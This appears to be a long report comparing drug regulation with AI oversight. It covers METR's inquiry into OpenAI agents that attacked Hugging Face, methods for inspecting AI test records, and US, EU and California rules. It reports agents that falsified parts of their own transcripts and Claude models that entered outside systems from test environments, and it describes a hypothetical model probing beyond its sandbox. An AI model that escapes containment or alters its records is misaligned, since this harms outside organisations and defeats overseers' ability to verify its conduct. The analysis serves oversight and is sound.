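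They couldn't collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for it. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more. They told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how much was missing.

On the second visit, they found a way to estimate how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They took a random sample of messages from their copy of the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They found it for only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

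OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, the investigators took 100 messages and identified the likely author of 99. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had small gaps, so the records covered only a bit over 90% of the activity.

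AI inspectors should copy the investigators' method of comparing one set of records with another that should match it. The comparison showed that the investigators' first set of transcripts was far from complete. OpenAI's cooperation also mattered, because it had planned only one visit and could have stopped there. The extra transcripts changed the findings, because the investigators didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

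The three investigators also couldn't read all the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed a lie.

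OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR was free to describe the terms of the inquiry, and it says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions except where noted. It also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

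OpenAI published its own account the same day. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. It acknowledged that earlier signals could have led to a faster response and that its monitoring was inadequate. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents and included no code or examples of their messages. METR had not seen this account before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of the inquiry.

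Critics disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. Another critic objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. This critic wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Both points are fair. The inquiry produced far more evidence than a company statement would have, but OpenAI decided which period it covered and what the public could read.

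According to The Decoder, METR has asked for outside researchers to lead or review future inquiries into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had encrypted it and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### What makes an AI inspection easier or harder

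In several ways, an AI inspector has an easier job than a drug inspector. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and each runs most of its tests on its own computers. A small team could visit each company several times a year, whereas the FDA's hundred or so inspectors have to cover hospitals and clinics around the world.

Records of AI tests can also be far more complete than a patient's chart, which contains what a doctor chose to write down. A computer can log every word a model produced and every command it ran. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 transcripts from a test and has altered 50 of them. If an inspector can recognize an altered transcript, checking 60 at random gives about a 96% chance of catching at least one. If the developer altered only five, the chance falls to about 27%, so the inspector should also use software to search the whole set for signs that the model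 succeeded.

An inspector can also repeat the test, which is impossible with a patient from last year's trial. The new transcripts won't match the old ones exactly, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but the success rates should be similar. If Heron's true success rate is 2%, there is less than one chance in a thousand that it will succeed nine or more times in 100 new attempts. Such a result would mean that something was wrong with the first test or different about the second.

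The main disadvantage is that the developer controls both the report and the original records. In a drug trial, the charts usually belong to hospitals, so a sponsor would need someone else's help to change them. A developer can edit or delete files on its own servers, and an AI model with enough access might do so too. Outside records can help verify the developer's. At OpenAI, for instance, the transcripts matched Hugging Face's statement that it had cut off the agents on July 13.

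For ordinary tests, developers could create an outside record by sending a checker a hash of each day's logs, as they would for a stored checkpoint. This only works if the logs were accurate when they were hashed, so the logging system should run on a separate computer that the model being tested can't reach. Developers could also use the system that assigns computing time to give the checker a daily count of runs, which would make it harder to hide discarded runs.

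Secrecy and security are harder to deal with. AI test records can contain dangerous biological information, ways around safeguards and details that competitors would pay for, whereas a stolen list of patients' blood pressures would violate their privacy but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Charnock and colleagues point to precautions from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts that expire, and a record of every file a visitor opens. They also warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. These precautions take staff time, but banks and drug factories already accommodate inspectors.

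The biggest obstacle is that METR and other private evaluators have no general right to enter a developer's offices or demand its records, so they see only what the company agrees to show them. A careful inspector can work around incomplete logs and confidential details, but can't inspect a company that refuses to let anyone in.

### An inspection of Heron's test

With a right of entry, a small team could check Heron's hacking test in about two weeks:

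1. Before the visit, the developer sends a list of every run it started, with the score, the reason for any exclusion and a hash of the transcript.
2. The inspectors compare the number of runs with the computing records and ask about any that are missing.
3. At the developer's office, they read 60 transcripts chosen at random, along with those of all the discarded runs and any that ended unusually early.
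4. They score these transcripts themselves before looking at the developer's scores.
5. They run the stored checkpoint 100 more times with the original configuration.
6. They interview the engineers separately and ask which tests the team tried and abandoned.

The inspectors would probably need AI to help them read long transcripts. They should use a model from a different developer and test it by planting errors in copies of some transcripts. If it found only 12 of 20 planted errors, they should not rely on it to declare the rest of the records clean. They would also need a way to receive complaints, since an engineer who knows about a deleted run can direct them to it much faster than they could find it by random sampling.

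The inspectors' public report could leave out the details of the hacking methods and still give the number of runs, the number of scoring errors and the success rate in the repeated test. If the developer redacted anything else, the inspectors should be allowed to say what kind of evidence was removed and whether their conclusion depended on it. METR already has that right at Anthropic, and a regulator could make it a minimum condition for accepting an outside review.

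## Who checks, who pays and who can refuse approval

Unlike METR, the FDA seldom has to rely on a company's goodwill, because a sponsor that withholds its records can't sell its drug. This power to refuse approval supports most of the other drug safeguards, and AI regulators mostly lack it.

### Why sponsors cooperate with the FDA

A sponsor whose new drug would earn $1.2 billion a year loses about $100 million for each month of delay, and may never recover it because the patent keeps running. If a reviewer asks for missing patient files, finding them is much cheaper than arguing. Sponsors also register their trials, keep samples and add positive controls to avoid such delays.

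Sponsors also have to return to the FDA for approval of later drugs. Under a 1991 policy, if a company submits false data, the agency can stop reviewing its other applications until the company shows that its data are reliable. AI developers would return to a regulator even more often, since they release new models so quickly. But a start-up that plans to release only one open-weight model has little to lose from a regulator's distrust.

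Companies cooperate less once the FDA has no pending approval to refuse, which is probably one reason they leave so many promised follow-up studies unfinished. US law requires many researchers to post their trial results within a year of finishing, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of them and had posted any results, on time or late, for 64%. The government had not fined anyone. Industry sponsors did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they expected to seek approval for another drug or because they employ more people to do the paperwork.

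Some safeguards can work even if nobody can refuse approval, as long as someone else controls something the company wants. Medical journals got researchers to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. An insurer or a large customer could likewise ignore any null result that lacks a positive control. Hashes need even less enforcement, because anyone who holds the original hash can detect a changed file.

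Inspectors need legal power to demand evidence, but not necessarily the power to refuse approval. Tax inspectors can demand a company's accounts without having licensed the company. An AI regulator could have a similar right to see test records, backed by fines, even if it could not block a release.

### Where the gate stands

FDA oversight of a drug's sponsor begins long before the drug can be sold. The sponsor must wait 30 days after applying before it starts the first human trial, and the FDA can impose a clinical hold during that period or later. These rules protect people who have agreed to take part in the trial.

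Most approval checks on AI models apply at public release, but models have already harmed outsiders before then. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. The organizations whose systems were entered had not agreed to take part, as volunteers in drug trials do, so the argument for an earlier check is stronger for AI than for drugs.

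Current rules only partly cover models before release. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and the law gives it no power to stop the internal use.

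A regulator could approve the test site rather than each model, because the 30-day wait before a drug's first dose would be awkward to copy directly. AI has no clear equivalent of a first dose, since a developer saves new checkpoints throughout training and may test dozens of them. Before running agents with strong hacking skills, the developer would file a plan covering network connections, monitoring and who can shut the agents down. If the regulator didn't object within 30 days, the developer could use the site for successive models. If an agent escaped, the regulator could order a hold until the developer had fixed the fault.

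Approving a site takes less judgement than approving a model, because inspectors can test whether a network is cut off from the internet. But they would have to repeat the test, since one wrong setting could reconnect it.

### The American rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It addresses one danger, hacking. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, with no minimum, before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on model testing authorizes a licensing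 requirement.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But outsiders know little about how it works. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a report on the NSA's role, the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

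The government also found a way to block a release without a licensing law. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even inside the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone until July 1. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) treats the result as effectively a licensing system.

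The Cato Institute argues that this was worse than a formal licence. By its account, another private company had raised the concern about Fable, and the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Nobody outside knew what would make the models safe enough to return. When the FDA turns down a drug, by contrast, it sends the sponsor a letter explaining what is missing.

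The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the law, however capable it is. By the time a developer that meets both thresholds releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but it generally has to describe what it removed. It must keep the full version for five years, and drug laboratories must keep their retained pills for at least as long.

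An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't require them. A later analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi (2026) is more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* and presents the law as a way to produce evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

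On September 29, 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It would give the government no way to punish a signatory that dropped its outside auditor. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

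### The European powers

The European Commission has the strongest legal right to AI evidence. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also withdraw a model from the EU market (RANE, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Commission is meant to start with a request for information and escalate from there.

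Under a 2026 implementing regulation, the European Commission must specify the tools, conditions and time limit when it demands access to a model. It can set minimum speeds so that a developer can't hinder an evaluation with a slow connection. The regulation also covers the use of independent experts. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding information.

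A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. If officials discover a problem a month later, they can order the model off the market, but they can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

| Rules | Who can demand evidence | Who can refuse or stop a release | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | FDA | FDA, before human trials and before sale | Lost approvals, bans, fines and prosecution |
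| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers volunteer access | Nobody under the order, though the government used export controls in June | None in the order, though knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission, but only after release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody routinely; large developers must publish summaries | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |

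### What a false statement costs

Besides fining a company that submits false data, the FDA can reject the application, withdraw an approval it has already given and stop reviewing the company's other products. In 1992, after the generic-drug scandal, Congress barred people convicted of certain crimes connected with drug approval from working for drug companies in any capacity. Companies can also lose the right to apply for generic approvals for up to ten years, or permanently for a repeat offence. In 2009, because of false test data, the FDA stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one of the Indian factories of Ranbaxy, a generic-drug maker. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million.

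The FDA doesn't always use these powers. In 2019 it approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy from a Novartis subsidiary. Only afterwards did the company tell the agency that animal data had been manipulated, although it had known before the approval. The FDA kept the treatment on the market and imposed no penalty.

Whether a penalty deters lying depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and could gain $300 million by hiding a bad result and releasing a model two months early. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is too small by itself to deter the developer at any realistic rate of inspection. The EU's maximum is $600 million. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected EU fine is $60 million, so a developer that cared only about money would still lie. If inspections raised the chance to 60%, the expected fine would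 be $360 million, which is more than the developer would gain by lying.

California also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, which are common in a young field. But it makes test records more important, because the attorney general will need them to show that a developer knew its published score was wrong.

### How drug regulation protects independence

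The people who judge a drug shouldn't gain from their verdict. FDA reviewers are government employees, and those who handle applications generally can't own shares in drug companies. It is harder to control where they work next. In a 2016 study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found that of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. A reviewer who hopes to join a company has a reason not to annoy it, though these figures don't prove that the reviewers who left had been lenient.

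For difficult decisions, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who usually discuss the evidence and vote in public. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. In November 2020, none of the 11 advisers thought that the single favourable trial of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was strong enough to serve as the main evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, based on a surrogate endpoint, and three advisers resigned. Because the committee had met in public, everyone could see that the agency had overruled it.

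Advisers have conflicts too, because the leading experts on a disease often work with the companies that treat it. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15 years of votes by almost 1,400 committee members. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it as members without ties. For those who had served on that company's advisory board, the odds were about five times those of members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. If the same holds for AI, an evaluator that works with several developers is safer than one that depends on a single developer, even if the total payments are the same.

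A data monitoring committee protects patients while a trial is still running. Its members see which patients are taking the drug, while the sponsor normally doesn't. The sponsor pays the members but can't use them to see the results early. In 2006, Pfizer was testing its heart drug torcetrapib against a comparison treatment in a trial of about 15,000 people. That December, the trial's committee counted 82 deaths among patients on the drug and 51 among the others, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial within days and abandoned the drug.

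AI developers could use a similar committee during internal testing. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, starts probing computers outside its test environment. A committee of a few outsiders with live access to the logs could recommend a halt while the engineers running the test were still debating whether the behavior was a glitch. The developer could ignore the recommendation, but it would have to explain why to its board or to a regulator.

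### Do fees and deadlines change decisions?

Before 1992, companies often waited years for a review because the FDA had too few staff. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees if it promised to finish most reviews by a deadline. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Companies pay it whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee doesn't reward the agency for approving. However, the programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA negotiates the new goals with industry.

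*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) reports that by 2018 fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the FDA staff who review new drugs. Reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one by 2017. It is hard to show whether the fees have made the FDA more lenient, because so much else changed over the same period.

The evidence about deadlines is better. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff disputed some of the data. In 2012 Carpenter, who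 also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

Faster reviews also helped patients. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee programme saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against an extreme upper limit of 56,000 years lost to unsafe drugs. Hiring more reviewers probably produced most of the benefit, and rushing to meet fixed deadlines may have caused some of the harm.

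An AI regulator should therefore copy the funding model but be careful with review deadlines. It could pause the deadline whenever a developer delivers a new checkpoint or missing logs, so that late evidence doesn't shorten the review. It should also track whether problems turn up more often in models it cleared in the last few days before the deadline.

### Who should pay AI evaluators

External evaluators have a harder funding problem than the FDA. If a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator could lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR did for its inquiry at OpenAI, avoids that pressure but depends on donors and on the developer's willingness to invite it back.

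How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment run with the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the regulator made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new payment rules alone.

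*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of private auditors with secure access to developers' confidential information. The auditors would check a company's claims and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and its security. They would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a developer, and developers couldn't shop around for lenient terms. The auditors' conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, which suits models that developers update every few weeks.

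The proposal also sets out four levels of confidence in an audit. At the lowest, which the researchers regard as the best of current practice, an auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. The researchers want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Several of the researchers work for organizations that could gain money or influence as auditors, including METR and Apollo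 Research. This potential conflict of interest is a reason to support the disclosure rules they propose, and to have someone else write the final version of those rules.

The Gujarat arrangement would be fairly simple to copy. A 0.1% levy on revenue would raise $20 million a year from a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about four times the FDA's fee for one drug application. A public body would hold the money and assign the evaluators. Assigning them at random may not work for tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons, since very few groups have the right experts, but the developer still shouldn't choose its own evaluator.

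Government testing doesn't rely on developers' money, but it can create other conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, because no outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models instead. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities.

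The FDA also sets standards and applies them, so combining the two jobs can't be the whole problem. But the FDA publishes its guidance, takes comments on it and releases its reviews of the drugs it approves, while the NSA's threshold is classified. The NSA also hacks foreign computers, which gives it an interest in the ability it is supposed to judge. Research centers would add a second opinion, but most of those the federation names depend for much of their money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Publishing the method, with the dangerous details removed, would let more people check it.

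### Protection for staff who speak to outside checkers

An engineer who knows that a colleague deleted a bad run can save inspectors weeks of work by telling them, but may be fired for it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

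This protection has large gaps for checking evidence. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them. The list of people to whom those employees can safely report doesn't include external evaluators. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees in the state. In the EU, people who work with AI providers can use a secure tool to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

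OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why the list matters. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also fear that how OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

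The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A developer has good reasons to control some information, including details that could help someone steal its weights. But if staff must guess what they may tell an evaluator, careful people will say very little. A written agreement at the start of each review would help. It could name the employees who may speak freely to the evaluator, list the few subjects that need permission, and allow the evaluator to interview those employees without a manager present.

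Drug regulation hasn't solved the problem of protecting whistleblowers either. Brook Jackson, who reported problems at three sites in Pfizer's vaccine trial, lost her job on the day she complained to the FDA. American law offers some whistleblowers a large reward for exposing fraud against the government, and a former Ranbaxy executive received more than $48 million. Such rewards work for drugs because public health programmes buy so many of them. They would cover AI only where the government had paid for a model because of false claims about it.

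### The case against approval power for AI

The Cato Institute argues that giving an agency power over AI releases invites industry capture and political interference, and that officials could punish companies they dislike. The June episode makes this a serious worry. But the government acted then without a licensing law, published criteria or a route of appeal, so the lack of a statutory approval power did not protect Anthropic. Cato also wants Congress to set up a process with clear limits. A formal process can still go wrong. Congressional investigators found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Aduhelm's maker before approving the drug.

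Nobody has shown how high a score on a hacking test makes a model too dangerous to release, so a regulator with a broad veto would partly be guessing. It could start with a narrower veto, like the FDA's power to refuse to review an application that is missing important parts, before anyone decides whether the drug works. An AI regulator could refuse a release if the developer had no positive control, couldn't account for all its runs or had tested a different checkpoint from the one it planned to release. Inspectors could check these things in days, and a developer could avoid refusal by doing the work. This veto wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model that it had reported honestly, so the regulator would still need rules on which safeguards such a model requires.

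Delay also depends on whether a developer can proceed when the regulator misses a deadline. A first human trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but a new drug can't be sold until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. An AI regulator could use the first rule for most updates and keep the second for models that cross a capability threshold. Automatic permission is risky if the regulator is short of staff, because developers could get models through without review by filing many applications at once.

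Foreign and open-weight models limit what any national veto can achieve. A regulator can stop a company from selling a model in its country, and perhaps stop local data centers from hosting it, but it can't stop people from downloading weights published abroad. If a foreign developer will release an equally capable open-weight model in six months, blocking the domestic one delays access to that capability by at most six months. That could be enough time for software companies to fix the flaws such a model would find, but it would help much less against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. Domestic developers would also lose customers in the meantime.

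## Watching for harm after release

Even a strict regulator lets some harmful products onto the market, so the FDA keeps watching a drug after approval and can restrict or remove it. AI developers monitor their models too, and in some ways they see much more than a drug company does.

### How the FDA learns that a drug is hurting people

Suppose a woman taking the blood pressure pill from earlier sections develops liver failure. Her doctor can report this to the FDA or the company, but usually has no legal duty to. But the company must, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, alert the FDA within 15 calendar days of first hearing about an event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. Liver failure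 still counts as unexpected if the label mentions only abnormal liver tests, because it is more severe.

The company must report an event without waiting to learn whether the pill caused it. The rule generally covers any event associated with a drug, anywhere in the world, and sending a report doesn't count as admitting fault. The company must then investigate and send any new information within another 15 days. It reports less urgent events every quarter for three years and once a year after that. If it fails to report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

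A 2015 study by Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic found that companies submitted about 10% of their reports of serious, unexpected events after the deadline. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills cites the study and urges the FDA to deter other companies by withdrawing approvals from a couple of the worst offenders.

Individual reports work best for events that rarely happen without the drug, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person. They are less useful for common illnesses, because many people who take a popular drug would have fallen ill anyway. To find out whether a drug raises the rate of a common illness, the FDA needs to compare people who take it with similar people who don't.

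In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for making such comparisons, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep patients' records on their own computers. The FDA sends them a program that counts, for example, how many people had a serious bleed after starting each of two drugs. They run it and send back the totals, so the FDA doesn't need to collect everyone's medical records.

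Sentinel can also correct a false alarm. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A pilot version of Sentinel found that patients starting the older drug warfarin bled more often. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding when a new drug caused it. But a later FDA study of older patients had mixed results, finding that dabigatran caused more bleeding in the stomach and intestines than warfarin and less in the brain.

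If existing records aren't enough to answer a question, the FDA can require the company to run a follow-up study. It can also restrict who gets a drug. For example, the acne drug isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so doctors, pharmacies and patients have to enrol in a special programme, and patients who could become pregnant need pregnancy tests.

The FDA more often changes the label. By 2013, five of the 20 drugs it approved in 2008 had received a new or expanded boxed warning, the most prominent kind, according to *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*. The last resort is to take the drug off the market, which companies usually do themselves once the evidence is strong enough.

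### Five years of Vioxx

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) shows how long it can take to detect a drug's harms after release. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials. The trials showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes, but many were short.

In 2000 Merck got the results of a trial comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. The Vioxx group had 20 heart attacks and the naproxen group had 4. The published article left out three of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does, and the trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

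The answer came from a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. It compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 people for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

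Individual doctors could hardly have noticed this. A doctor with 20 patients like those in the colon trial would expect one of these events about every six years if the patients weren't taking Vioxx, and about every three years if they were. Each would look like an ordinary heart attack or stroke in an older person.

The same could happen with AI. If a model helps criminals write slightly better fraudulent emails, the police may see a few more fraud cases without learning that the criminals used AI. Victims' reports are therefore a poor measure of AI misuse, even if victims are willing to make them.

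### How much drug surveillance misses

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had estimated how many drug side effects go unreported. The median estimate was 94%. At that rate, regulators would hear about only 60 of every 1,000 side effects. For particular serious reactions the median was 85%, so they would hear about 150 of every 1,000.

The share of side effects that go unreported also varies widely, so regulators can't reliably estimate the true number from the reports they receive. In the middle half of the studies, that share ranged from 82% to 98%. If a regulator receives 60 reports, the true number could be about 330 at the lower rate or 3,000 at the higher one.

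Follow-up studies have a mixed record too. Five years after drugs were approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do such studies and had submitted another eight for the FDA to review. These studies matter most for drugs approved quickly. The 2008 drugs given expedited review had been tested for effectiveness in a median of 104 patients taking the drug, compared with 580 for the others.

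The newer figures look better, but they measure different things:

- *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022) reviewed 27 articles and a range of government reports. It never found a completion rate above two-thirds, for either the studies the law requires or those companies agree to do. But more than half of the studies produced new information for doctors or led to regulatory action.
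- RAPS reported that 1,147 of 1,636 open required studies (70%) were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year.
- Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, described an analysis of drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. Companies had completed 76 of the 88 follow-up trials it examined (86%).

The 86% figure covers only clinical trials, for 59 of 370 drugs, whereas the 2008 figure includes other kinds of study. The 70% figure can include unfinished studies. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* explains that a study counts as on schedule even before it starts, provided its planned start date hasn't passed. The report also shows that companies failed to send 101 of the 750 yearly progress reports due in fiscal year 2024. Compliance has probably improved since 2008, but these figures can't show by how much.

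### How a developer looks for misuse

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for harm without waiting for victims to report it, because every request passes through those servers. Misuse monitoring usually begins with classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of danger. They can block an answer immediately or flag it for someone to review.

Human review of flagged conversations is essential because serious misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations involve serious misuse, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. It will flag 90 conversations that involve serious misuse and about 10,000 that don't, so if the developer banned every flagged user, more than 99% of the bans would be mistakes.

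Investigators examine the account behind a worrying request. They can read its other conversations and look for accounts that share its payment details or network address. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's investigators also get leads from outside partners and public sources. If they find misuse, they ban the accounts involved and use what they learn to improve the classifiers. They may also warn governments and other developers.

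In May 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous, and this work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They would have learned none of this from the blocked request alone.

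### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this case and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include espionage, theft, fraud and weapons development.

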